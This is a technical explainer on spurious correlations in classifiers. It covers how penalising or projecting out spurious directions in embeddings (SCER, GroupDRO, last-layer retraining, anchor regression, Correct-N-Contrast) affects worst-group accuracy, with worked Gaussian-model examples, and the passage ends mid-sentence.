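# Penalising and projecting out spurious directions in learned embeddings to improve worst-group accuracy

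## What are worst-group error, spurious directions and core directions?

A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that links a property of the inputs to the right answer, although the property does not determine that answer. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, can reach high accuracy by relying on such a pattern, but it fails on inputs where the pattern does not hold. Those inputs are usually rare, so the failures have little effect on overall accuracy. Researchers therefore also measure accuracy separately on each kind of input and report the worst result.

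One family of remedies uses the embedding, the vector that a neural network computes for each input just before its final layer. A misleading property often corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. Some methods add a penalty to the training loss when the final layer relies on that direction, and others remove the direction from the embedding.

### Groups and worst-group error

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, now a standard test case. Its images show birds cut out of one collection of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

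The background here is the spurious attribute: it goes with the class in the training data but does not determine it. A group consists of all examples that share one class and one value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four. The 4,795 training images comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and just 56 waterbirds on land. (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the same four sizes against the wrong group names.)

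Worst-group error is the error rate on the group where the classifier does worst:

worst-group error = max over groups g of P(prediction ≠ class | example belongs to g)

Worst-group accuracy is one minus worst-group error, and it can be far below average accuracy. A classifier that uses only the background labels every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird. On images in the training proportions, it gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 out of 4,795 right, or 95.0%. But it gets every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong, so its worst-group error is 100%. Milder failures barely change the average. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the data, so misclassifying 40% of them lowers average accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

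Real networks behave this way. In Sagawa and colleagues' standard training run, a ResNet-50, a common image network, reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% on its worst group. Their test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups have enough images to measure accuracy. They calculate the average by weighting each of the four group accuracies by that group's share of the training data.

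### The other benchmarks

Five other datasets recur in this literature, and all have the same structure.

CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, and the task is to classify hair as blond or not blond. Gender is the spurious attribute because blond men make up only about 1% of the training set.

The task in ColorMNIST is to classify a handwritten digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), with each digit coloured red or green. The experimenters flip 25% of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most about 75% of the time. In the training data, colour agrees with the label in 80% to 99% of cases, depending on the version, so it predicts the label better than shape does. In the test data, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

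The version of MetaShift these papers use contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. It is the smallest and least imbalanced of the benchmarks.

CivilComments contains online comments, and the task is to detect toxic ones. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as a religion or a gender. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that two versions are in use. One keeps eight identities separate, which gives 16 overlapping groups, and the other merges them into a single attribute, which gives four groups. Worst-group scores from the two versions are not comparable.

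MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a network can use them as a shortcut.

The counts below come from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SCER, a method that penalises reliance on spurious directions.

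| Benchmark | Training examples | Largest group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 3,498 | 56 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 71,629 | 1,387 |
| ColorMNIST, 80% correlation | 30,000 | 12,228 | 3,002 |
| ColorMNIST, 95% correlation | 30,000 | 14,518 | 731 |
| ColorMNIST, 99% correlation | 30,000 | 15,111 | 138 |
| MetaShift | 2,276 | 789 | 196 |
| CivilComments, eight identities | 148,304 | 31,282 | 1,003 |
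| CivilComments, four groups | 269,038 | 148,186 | 12,731 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 67,376 | 1,521 |

### Embeddings, heads and the two directions

A neural classifier consists of an encoder and a linear head. The encoder turns an input into its embedding h, which in a ResNet-50 is a list of 2,048 numbers. The linear head scores each class by taking the inner product of h with that class's weight vector and adding a constant, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single weight vector β and constant b are enough, and the classifier predicts "waterbird" when β·h + b is positive.

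Averaging the embeddings of all the images in a group gives the group's mean embedding, μ. The two directions are differences between such means:

spurious direction = μ(landbird, water) − μ(landbird, land)

core direction = μ(waterbird, land) − μ(landbird, land)

The spurious direction is the difference between the mean embeddings of two groups with the same class but different backgrounds, while the core direction is the difference between the means of two groups with the same background but different classes. One could equally well compute the spurious direction from waterbirds, or the core direction from birds on water. Park and colleagues assume in their proofs that this would give the same directions. If it does, the four group means form a parallelogram.

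The four groups can be drawn as the corners of a parallelogram, with landbirds on land at (0, 0), landbirds on water at (3, 0), waterbirds on land at (1, 2) and waterbirds on water at (4, 2). The bottom and top edges are the spurious direction, (3, 0), and the left and right edges are the core direction, (1, 2). The diagonal from landbirds on land to waterbirds on water is the sum of these two directions, (4, 2). About 95% of the training images belong to the groups at the ends of this diagonal.

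Suppose the head's weight vector points along that diagonal, β = (4, 2), with the boundary through the midpoint (2, 1). Both large groups fall on the correct side. But the mean of the waterbirds on land scores 4(1 − 2) + 2(2 − 1) = −2, so it is misclassified as landbird, and the mean of the landbirds on water scores +2, so it is misclassified as waterbird. If we keep the embeddings and midpoint the same and change only the head's weights to β = (0, 1), both waterbird means score +1 and both landbird means score −1, so all four are classified correctly.

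Alignment measures this difference as the inner product of β with a direction, divided by the standard deviation of the head's score. If the embeddings in each group have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the score's standard deviation is the length of β. The head (4, 2) then has an alignment of 12/√20 ≈ 2.7 with the spurious direction and 8/√20 ≈ 1.8 with the core direction. For the head (0, 1), the alignments are 0 and 2.

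There is some indirect evidence that the parallelogram describes real embeddings well. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's class scores for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of its scores for the background alone and for the bird alone. An exact parallelogram would produce additive scores like these, but additive scores do not show that every coordinate of the embedding is additive. With more than two classes or attribute values, there are several differences of each kind, and SCER averages them.

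### ERM and GroupDRO

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the network's parameters θ to minimise the average loss over the training examples. Every image counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight in the Waterbirds objective. A large network will still fit those 56 if it is trained for long enough. In Sagawa and colleagues' standard run, training accuracy was 100% in every group, and worst-group accuracy fell to 60.0% only on new images.

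Worst-group accuracy is even lower when training stops early. After one pass through the data, their ERM network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to what the background-only classifier would score. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) suggests why. In its analysis, when the spurious feature is frequent and stronger than the core feature, a network fits the spurious feature much faster and tends to ignore the core feature early in training.

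Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) replaces the average with the worst case. If L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g, it seeks

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Jumping to whichever group is worst at each step makes training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for every group. The weights are positive and sum to one. In the form that SCER uses, each training step does the following:

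1. Compute the loss L_g of each group on the current batch.
2. Multiply each weight by exp(η L_g), where η is a small step size, then divide all the weights by their sum.
3. Take a gradient step on θ to reduce the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g.

Suppose four groups each start at weight 0.25, with η = 0.01, and one group has a loss of 2.0 while the others have 0.1. Each step raises the high-loss group's weight by about 2% relative to the rest. If the losses stayed constant for 100 steps, its weight would reach 0.69 and the others would fall to 0.10 each. In practice, that group's loss falls as its weight grows, so the shift slows.

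Sagawa and colleagues tested fixed weights by sampling every group equally often. On Waterbirds, this gave 88.0% worst-group accuracy, fairly close to GroupDRO's 91.4%. On MultiNLI, it gave 64.8%, which was below even ERM's 66.4% and far below GroupDRO's 77.7%. Some groups are harder to fit than others of the same size, and fixed weights don't adjust for this.

GroupDRO has little effect when a network fits every training example, because the loss is then almost zero in every group, however the groups are weighted. On CelebA, under standard settings, ERM and GroupDRO both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy. With a much heavier penalty on large parameters, which kept the network from fitting every example, GroupDRO reached 86.7% while ERM fell to 37.8%. GroupDRO also requires a group label for every training example.

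### Why intervene at the embedding?

GroupDRO changes how the whole network trains, but Kirichenko and colleagues gave a reason to think that much of the problem is in the head. They trained networks with ERM on their own version of Waterbirds and then tested them on birds against a plain grey background. A network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test images reached 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a network whose training data contained no birds on the "wrong" background went from 38.4% to 94%. Training on grey backgrounds from the start gave 95.5%, which is only slightly better. So the networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the background was causing them to misclassify some images.

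Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the encoder but replaces the head with a new one, fitted by logistic regression on a small set in which all groups are the same size. On the standard Waterbirds benchmark, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The new head used only the old embeddings, so they must already have contained the core feature. The same is true in the parallelogram example, where (0, 1) succeeds on the same points on which (4, 2) fails. But the core feature was much harder to recover in synthetic images that joined a simple digit to a photograph of a car or truck, with digit and class perfectly correlated.

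Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) later qualified the claim in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They tried last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

Earlier work had reported that retraining the head helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data, which would suggest that retraining itself has some benefit. To find the source of the gain, Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and a head retrained at a given ratio did about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio. This suggests that some of the gain attributed to retraining comes from the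 balanced data. If anything, the result supports the claim about embeddings, since an encoder trained on unbalanced data was nearly as useful as one trained on balanced data. Hill and colleagues say there is still no substantial theoretical justification for why ERM should learn the core feature at all.

The more serious challenge is that the core and spurious features may be mixed in the embedding. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, used images that join a digit (the spurious part) to a photograph of an object (the core part). They swapped one part at a time for the same part of another image and recorded how much the network's output changed. The core part accounted for 69.9% of the change for ERM, 81.6% after retraining the head, and 95.6% for a network trained without any spurious correlation. Adding a layer before the head brought the share only to 83.0%, so a lack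 of capacity in the head does not seem to be the main problem.

Chew and Wang trace the mixing to average pooling, where many image networks average each feature over all positions in the picture. A single feature may respond to the digit in one place and the object in another, and averaging merges the two responses into one number. When they replaced the average with a learned weighting of positions and retrained it together with the head, the core share rose to 95.2%.

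Their Waterbirds results are also more modest than the 2022 ones. Retraining the head raised accuracy on the minority groups from 67.4% to 73.3%, compared with 76.7% for GroupDRO. They used a smaller network and started it from random parameters, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues started from one already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. Some of the core feature that a new head recovers on Waterbirds probably comes from that earlier training. Pooling also does not fully explain mixed features. On a coloured-digit dataset, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, the learned weighting did no better than retraining the head alone.

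## Why does alignment with a spurious direction raise worst-group error?

A head that gives weight to the background raises its score for every bird on water and lowers it by the same amount for every bird on land. This moves the scores of waterbirds on water further onto the correct side of the boundary, but moves those of waterbirds on land towards the wrong side. Alignment with the spurious direction is the size of this shift relative to the random spread of the scores. If the embeddings have a normal distribution, the alignments with the spurious and core directions determine the error rate in every group.

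### The Gaussian model

Park and colleagues prove this in a simplified model of the embedding space. They adapted the model from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), who used it in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* to analyse LISA, a method that trains on blends of pairs of examples. The model makes five assumptions:

1. Within each group, the embeddings have a normal distribution around the group's mean.
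2. All four groups share one covariance matrix S, which describes how widely the embeddings scatter around their mean in each direction.
3. The core difference Dc is the same on both backgrounds, and the spurious difference Ds is the same for both classes, so the four means form a parallelogram.
4. Half of the training examples belong to each class, and half have each background.
5. The rare groups (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water) are almost absent from the training data.

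Park and colleagues defend the shared covariance by citing earlier work in which deep embeddings had largely the same covariance across groups. They also cite neural collapse, the tendency of embeddings within a class to cluster tightly late in training. But neural collapse is awkward support, because if it ran to completion, all the training images of one class would have the same embedding and Ds would be zero on the training data.

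### The error in each group

Let m be the centre of the parallelogram. The four group means are then:

waterbird on water: m + Dc/2 + Ds/2

landbird on land: m − Dc/2 − Ds/2

waterbird on land: m + Dc/2 − Ds/2

landbird on water: m − Dc/2 + Ds/2

Suppose the head's boundary passes through m, so that the head predicts "waterbird" when β·(h − m) is positive. Within any group this score has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = √(βᵀSβ). Its mean for waterbirds on land is (β·Dc − β·Ds)/2. Dividing by σ turns the two inner products into alignments:

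c = β·Dc / σ (core alignment)

s = β·Ds / σ (spurious alignment)

The head misclassifies a waterbird on land when the score is negative. The mean lies (c − s)/2 standard deviations above zero, so this happens with probability Φ(−(c − s)/2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The same steps for the other groups give:

error in both common groups = Φ(−c/2 − s/2)

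error in both rare groups = Φ(−c/2 + s/2)

Φ is an increasing function, so the worst group is the one with the larger number inside the brackets. The larger of −s/2 and s/2 is |s|/2, which gives

worst-group error = Φ(|s|/2 − c/2)

Park and colleagues write a plus-or-minus sign where this formula has the absolute value. They use the plus when s is positive and the rare groups are worst, and the minus when s is negative and the common groups are worst. The absolute value covers both cases and makes clear that, for a given c, the best value of s is zero.

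In the parallelogram example, the alignments calculated earlier give the head (4, 2) a worst-group error of Φ(2.7/2 − 1.8/2) = Φ(0.45), or 67%. The head (0, 1) has a worst-group error of Φ(0 − 2/2) = Φ(−1), or 16%.

The formula holds for any weight vector β, however it was trained, and does not need the fifth assumption. Park and colleagues place the boundary at the mean of all the training embeddings, which they calculate for data containing only the common groups. But if the classes and the backgrounds are each split evenly, the overall mean is m at any strength of correlation.

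Moving the boundary t standard deviations away from m increases the margin for one class and reduces it for the other by the same amount, so the worst-group error becomes Φ(|s|/2 − c/2 + |t|). For a fixed β, this error is lowest when the boundary passes through m.

The assumption that the groups share a covariance also matters. If one group's scores had twice the spread of the others, its error would rise as much as if its margin were halved. With c = 2 and s = 0, its error would be 31% instead of 16%, even though the head ignored the background completely. Lowering the alignment would not reduce that part of the error.

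### Which direction does ERM learn?

Suppose now that nearly all waterbirds are on water and nearly all landbirds are on land. Each class is then close to a single normal distribution with covariance S. Write δ for the difference between the two class means. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

log [p(h | waterbird) / p(h | landbird)] = δᵀS⁻¹(h − m)

The terms that are quadratic in h are identical for the two classes, so they cancel and leave a linear function. Since the classes are equally common, this function is also the log odds that the image shows a waterbird. ERM with the usual cross-entropy loss fits a linear head by logistic regression, which models the log odds as a linear function of the embedding. With unlimited data it recovers this function, so its weight vector is S⁻¹δ. The class means are almost the means of the two common groups, and their difference is the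 diagonal of the parallelogram:

β(ERM) = S⁻¹(Dc + Ds)

Almost every training image has either both the core and spurious features or neither, so the training data does little to separate them. ERM therefore weights both the core difference and the spurious difference.

Substituting this β into the formula for the rare groups gives a simple condition. Write |v| = √(vᵀS⁻¹v) for the length of a vector measured in within-group standard deviations. Then

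s − c = (|Ds|² − |Dc|²) / |Dc + Ds|

ERM has an error above 50% on the rare groups, which is worse than chance, exactly when the spurious difference is longer than the core difference (s > c). The angle between the two directions affects how far the error is from 50%, but not whether it is above or below.

### A worked example

Let the embedding have two coordinates, with S equal to the identity matrix, Dc = (2, 0) and Ds = (0, 3). The first coordinate depends only on the bird and the second only on the background. Both have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, so the background is the clearer signal.

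When the correlation is nearly total, ERM learns the head β = (2, 3). Its score has a standard deviation of √13 ≈ 3.61, so c = 4/3.61 ≈ 1.11 and s = 9/3.61 ≈ 2.50. The error is Φ(−1.80) = 3.6% in the common groups and Φ(0.69) = 75.6% in the rare ones. The table compares this head with three others. The average column is calculated with 95% of each class on its usual background.

| Head β | Core alignment c | Spurious alignment s | Error, common groups | Error, rare groups | Average error |
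|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3), ERM | 1.11 | 2.50 | 3.6% | 75.6% | 7.2% |
| (2, 1), background weight cut | 1.79 | 1.34 | 5.9% | 41.2% | 7.6% |
| (1, 0), background removed | 2.00 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| (2, −1), overshoot | 1.79 | −1.34 | 41.2% | 5.9% | 39.4% |

Cutting the background weight from 3 to 1 nearly halves the worst-group error and raises the average error by less than half a percentage point. Removing the background brings the error in all four groups to 15.9%, the lowest worst-group error any linear head can reach here. If the weight drops to −1, a water background counts as evidence for a landbird. The 41.2% error moves to the common groups, and the average error rises. A penalty on spurious alignment should therefore shrink the background weight to zero but not make it negative.

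Removing the spurious direction works so well partly because Ds is perpendicular to Dc and the scatter is equal in all directions, so the head loses none of the core signal. If Ds and Dc overlapped, removing Ds would also remove some of the core signal.

The background also helps predict the label in the rare groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses a similar model, with one core and one spurious feature of unit variance, and derives the best head for each kind of group separately. The two heads have the same core weight, opposite spurious weights and equal error rates. In the example here, the best head for the rare groups alone would be (2, −3), with an error of 3.6%. But a single linear head can give the background weight only one sign, so any gain from the background in one pair of groups comes with a loss in the other. The core-only head gives up the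 gain in both pairs.

With unlimited data, GroupDRO would also reach the core-only head in this example. Flipping the sign of the background weight swaps the losses of the common and rare groups, and the loss is convex in the weights, so the larger of the two losses is smallest when the background weight is zero. Adding a penalty on spurious alignment would not change this head. If such a penalty improves on GroupDRO in practice, the gain must come from something this model omits, such as limited data or an encoder that changes during training.

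The example also assumes that the classes are equally common, but about 77% of the training images in Waterbirds are landbirds. With those class proportions and near-total correlation, ERM would keep β = (2, 3) but move the boundary 0.33 standard deviations in favour of landbirds. This shift would add to the harm from the background for waterbirds on land, raising their error from 75.6% to about 85%, and offset part of it for landbirds on water, lowering their error to about 64%.

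### ERM when the correlation is not total

Most benchmarks include a small number of examples from the rare groups, and ERM can learn something from them. Yao and colleagues give the head that least-squares regression on the class labels would produce at any strength of correlation. This head has the same direction as the one from linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a normal distribution with a common covariance.

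Let p be the share of each class on its usual background. Two things change when p is below 1. The average waterbird is no longer entirely "on water", so the difference between the class means shrinks from Dc + Ds to Dc + (2p − 1)Ds. Each class also now contains both backgrounds, which adds p(1 − p)DsDsᵀ to the covariance within a class. The head is

β ∝ (S + p(1 − p)DsDsᵀ)⁻¹ (Dc + (2p − 1)Ds)

At p = 0.95 in the worked example, the class means differ by (2, 2.7). The variance of the background coordinate within a class is 1 + 0.0475 × 9 = 1.43. The head is therefore (2, 2.7/1.43) = (2, 1.89), and its worst-group error is 62%. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of p.

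| Share on usual background | Head | Error, common groups | Error, rare groups | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (2, 0) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 80% | (2, 0.74) | 7.3% | 33.8% | 12.6% |
| 90% | (2, 1.33) | 4.8% | 49.8% | 9.3% |
| 95% | (2, 1.89) | 3.9% | 62.0% | 6.8% |
| 99% | (2, 2.70) | 3.6% | 72.9% | 4.3% |
| nearly 100% | (2, 3) | 3.6% | 75.6% | 3.6% |

The extreme assumption exaggerates the problem only moderately. Even when 20% of the images contradict the correlation, the rare groups have more than four times the error of the common ones. When the groups are balanced, the same method does not use the background at all, which fits the finding that refitting a head on balanced data helps a lot.

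LISA reaches a similar result by changing the data. One variant blends pairs of images that share a class but differ in background. On average, both classes then have the same mixture of backgrounds, so the difference between their means is Dc alone. Putting the worked example into Yao and colleagues' formulas gives the core-only head. Mixup, an older method that blends pairs at random, produces the same head as ERM with unlimited data, because random blending preserves the correlation.

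Linear discriminant analysis is a stand-in for the logistic regression that ERM performs. When p is below 1, each class is a mixture of two normal distributions, so the argument that the two methods agree no longer holds exactly. They can differ greatly when there are few examples. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares them on synthetic data with 1,026 dimensions. Discriminant analysis gave the spurious feature almost no weight with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression gave it substantial weight until it had thousands of examples. Logistic regression also put more weight on pure noise and needed the spurious feature to reach good average accuracy. In another setting from the same paper, discriminant analysis was less accurate than logistic regression, both on ordinary test data and under a shift. The 62% figure therefore describes roughly what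 ERM does with plentiful data, and a head trained on few examples may rely more on the background.

### What does ignoring the background cost on average?

At p = 0.95, the discriminant head has an average error of 6.8%, and no linear head with a central boundary does noticeably better. The core-only head, which ignores the background, has an average error of 15.9%, about 9 percentage points higher, but its worst-group error is 46 points lower. ERM uses the background because it minimises average error, and the background helps on 95% of the images.

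How the two heads compare on average error depends on the group proportions in the test data. If all four groups were equally common at test time, the discriminant head would average 33% error, while the core-only head would stay at 15.9%.

The trade-off also depends on how clear the core feature is. If Dc were (4, 0) instead of (2, 0), the discriminant head at p = 0.95 would have a worst-group error of 12% and an average error of 1.3%, while the core-only head would have 2.3% on both. Using the core-only head would then raise average error by only one point. Refitting the head on standard Waterbirds lowered average accuracy by about four points, which suggests that the bird is a clearer signal in those embeddings than the core feature is in the worked example.

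Lai and Muthukumar (2024) found a trade-off of this kind in a more realistic regime. In *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators*, they study a Gaussian model with a spurious feature and a classifier large enough to fit every training example. They weight some examples more heavily than others, and changing the size of these weights trades off worst-case robustness against average accuracy.

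### How does regularisation change the alignment?

The calculations so far assume unlimited data. Yao and colleagues also analyse finite samples, but their guarantee is useful only if a rare group has many more examples than the embedding has coordinates. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 coordinates, while Waterbirds has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. When coordinates outnumber examples, the result depends heavily on regularisation, meaning any pressure in training towards small or simple weights.

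*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on the squared length of the weight vector. Each input has a core part and a spurious part, with d coordinates each, and the target is a linear function of the core part plus noise. To measure reliance on the spurious part, the paper replaces only the core part of an input with an unrelated one and calculates the covariance C between the model's output on the new input and the original target. A model that ignores the spurious part has C = 0.

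Without a penalty, C is zero on average over the label noise, provided that the data determine a unique solution. In the worked example, however, ERM relies on the background even with unlimited data and no regularisation. The results differ because the core part in the analysis of C contains all the information the input carries about the target, so the background adds nothing. In the worked example's Gaussian model, the core coordinate is only a noisy indication of the class, so the background still changes the odds when a bird looks ambiguous.

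With a penalty, the model relies on the spurious part even though the core part would be enough. For large samples, Bombari and Mondelli prove that C is close to

θ*ᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ*

Here θ* is the true weight vector, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and P keeps only the spurious coordinates. The effective penalty τ grows with λ and is close to λ when examples far outnumber coordinates.

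A two-coordinate version of ColorMNIST, in which digit and colour each take the value +1 or −1, illustrates the correlation. If the correlation between them is 0.9 and the target is the digit, the formula gives C = 0.81τ/(τ² + 2τ + 0.19), and the ridge weights are as follows.

| Effective penalty τ | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Colour weight ÷ digit weight | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
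| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The penalty applies to squared weights, so two moderate weights on correlated coordinates are penalised less than one large weight. Increasing the penalty therefore shifts weight from digit to colour.

As the penalty grows, C first rises and then falls towards zero, and Bombari and Mondelli prove that it vanishes in general under a very large penalty. For a classifier, this fall is misleading because C shrinks only as all the weights shrink, while the ratio of colour weight to digit weight keeps rising towards 0.9. Worst-group error depends on alignment, which is divided by the standard deviation of the score and so does not change when all the weights shrink by the same factor. Bombari and Mondelli also assume outputs with a variance of one in their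 bound linking C to the loss on data where the two features are independent.

The worked example shows the same effect. As the penalty on the weights becomes very large, the head's direction approaches the plain difference between the class means, which is (2, 2.7) at p = 0.95. Without a penalty, the direction is (2, 1.89). The worst-group error rises from 62% to 73%, while the average error rises only from 6.8% to 7.1%. This fits the slight fall in ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA under a heavier penalty, although a deep network differs from ridge regression in many ways.

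Choosing the penalty by ordinary test performance does not avoid the problem. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, when examples sufficiently outnumber coordinates and the core coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where C is positive and still rising. Some reliance on the spurious part improves performance on test data with the same correlation as the training data, so tuning for average performance favours this reliance.

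Two properties of the data also affect reliance on the spurious part. The upper bound on C is looser when the core part nearly determines the spurious part, and when the spurious part varies mostly along a few strong directions. The second property is interpreted as a measure of simplicity, since a uniform background is an easy pattern to learn. In photographs of boats and trucks, C fell after the background's variation was evened out across directions.

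Large models can behave as if they had a penalty even when they have none. Bombari and Mondelli show this for random features models, two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. When such a network is much wider than the number of examples, its predictions approach those of ridge regression with an effective penalty of

2d·μ̃²/(n·μ₁²) + 2d·λ/(w·μ₁²)

where n is the number of examples, w is the width of the network, and μ̃²/μ₁² measures how nonlinear its activation function is. The first term remains when λ is zero. In their experiment with d = 400 and n = 2,000, the tanh activation gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious part. A nearly linear activation gave about 0.005 and almost no reliance. Ordinary two-layer networks trained on ColorMNIST and on the boats and trucks also relied on the spurious feature with almost no explicit penalty.

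Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had already found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020) that making a model larger can raise its error on minority groups while its average error falls. Two properties of the data drove the effect: the proportions of majority and minority examples (p in the Gaussian model) and the strength of the spurious signal relative to its noise (|Ds|). They argue that size matters because training favours solutions that memorise few examples. A large model can use the spurious feature for the majority and memorise the minority, which leaves it with no general rule for new minority images. In their experiments on large models, giving minority examples more weight did not fix this, but discarding majority examples until the groups were closer in size achieved low minority error.

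## What guarantees do penalties against spurious features have?

SCER penalises the head's alignment with spurious directions, and Park and colleagues support this penalty with an error formula for a Gaussian model of the embeddings. Several other methods penalise reliance on a misleading cue, but their theoretical support varies widely. The strongest theorem is for a method that predicts numbers rather than classes.

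### Anchor regression

In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) study linear regression on data from several sources, such as different locations or experimental batches. A variable A, which they call the anchor, records the source. The anchor may influence the inputs X, the target Y and any hidden variables, but none of these influences the anchor.

Let R = Y − X·β be the residual, the error left after predicting Y with weights β. Write P(R) for the part of R that a linear function of A can predict. If A records the batch, P(R) is the average residual in each batch. Anchor regression chooses β to minimise

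E[(R − P(R))²] + γ E[P(R)²]

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ adds a penalty on errors that differ systematically between batches.

The theorem assumes a linear system. Each variable is a linear function of the others, plus noise that is independent of A, plus a shift MA, where the matrix M describes how strongly the anchor moves each variable. In the test data, a new shift v replaces MA. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for every β,

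anchor loss = maximum over allowed shifts v of the expected squared error under v

A shift v is allowed if γM E[AAᵀ]Mᵀ − vvᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. This means that v must lie in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, and can be at most √γ times as large as a typical training shift.

This is because the residual in a linear system equals w·(noise + v), where v is the shift and w is a vector that depends on β. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the shift, so the expected square is E[(w·noise)²] + (w·v)². The first of these terms is the first term of the anchor loss. The largest value of (w·v)² over the allowed shifts is γwᵀM E[AAᵀ]Mᵀw, which is the second term of the loss.

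In one of their examples, A is +1 or −1 with equal probability and a hidden variable H affects both the input and the target:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

H and the two noise terms each have a variance of 1. Minimising the loss gives a weight of (4 + γ)/(2 + γ) on X. The table shows the expected squared error when a fixed shift replaces A in the test data.

| γ | Weight on X | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
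|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| very large | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The weight of 1 in the last row is the true causal effect of X on Y. Its error is the same under any shift, but it is the best choice only when shifts are large. With γ = 5, the guarantee covers shifts up to √5 ≈ 2.24.

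Anchor regression becomes a penalty on the spurious direction when the anchor is the background and the four groups are equally common. If the class and background are coded as +1 or −1, the background shifts the embedding by ±Ds/2 and is unrelated to the class, so the penalty term is γ(β·Ds)²/4. The anchor regression theorem covers test backgrounds up to √γ times as strong as those in the training data.

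In the original Waterbirds training data, however, the background predicts the class. A regression on A would attribute part of the class to the background, and the allowed shifts would move the two together, as in training. Worst-group error depends on performance when the background does not match the class. The anchor therefore has to come from outside the system, and a spurious attribute usually does not.

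The theorem also does not transfer directly to classification error, because its proof relies on splitting squared error into a noise part and a shift part. Classification error depends only on the sign of the score. If the target for a waterbird is +1, a score of +3 has a squared error of 4 although the prediction is right, while a score of −0.1 has a squared error of 1.21 and the prediction is wrong. The worst shift and the best β can therefore differ between squared error and classification error.

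The anchor loss is still an upper bound on the error rate under any allowed shift, because every misclassified example has a squared error of at least 1. But this bound can be loose. In the worked example with Dc = (2, 0), Ds = (0, 3) and balanced groups, the smallest possible anchor loss is 0.5, which guarantees an error rate of at most 50%, while the actual error rate is 15.9%.

### Correct-N-Contrast

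Anchor regression takes its inputs as given and changes only the weights. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, train the encoder so that images of the same class have similar embeddings whatever their background. They measure success by the average distance between two groups g and g′ of the same class:

d(g, g′) = average of |h(x) − h(x′)| over all pairs with x in g and x′ in g′

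They call this the alignment loss, but "cross-group distance" is a clearer name because the loss is a distance between embeddings and does not involve the head.

The method needs no group labels for training and works in two stages:

1. Train an ordinary network with ERM, using strong regularisation or early stopping so that it does not memorise the labels. Its predictions, or clusters of its embeddings, serve as guesses of the spurious attribute.
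2. Train a second network on batches built around a reference image. The "positives" share the reference's class but not its guessed attribute, while the "negatives" share its guessed attribute but not its class.

The second network minimises a weighted sum of the usual cross-entropy loss and a contrastive loss. For a reference embedding z, a positive z⁺ and negatives z⁻, all scaled to length 1, the contrastive loss averages terms of the form

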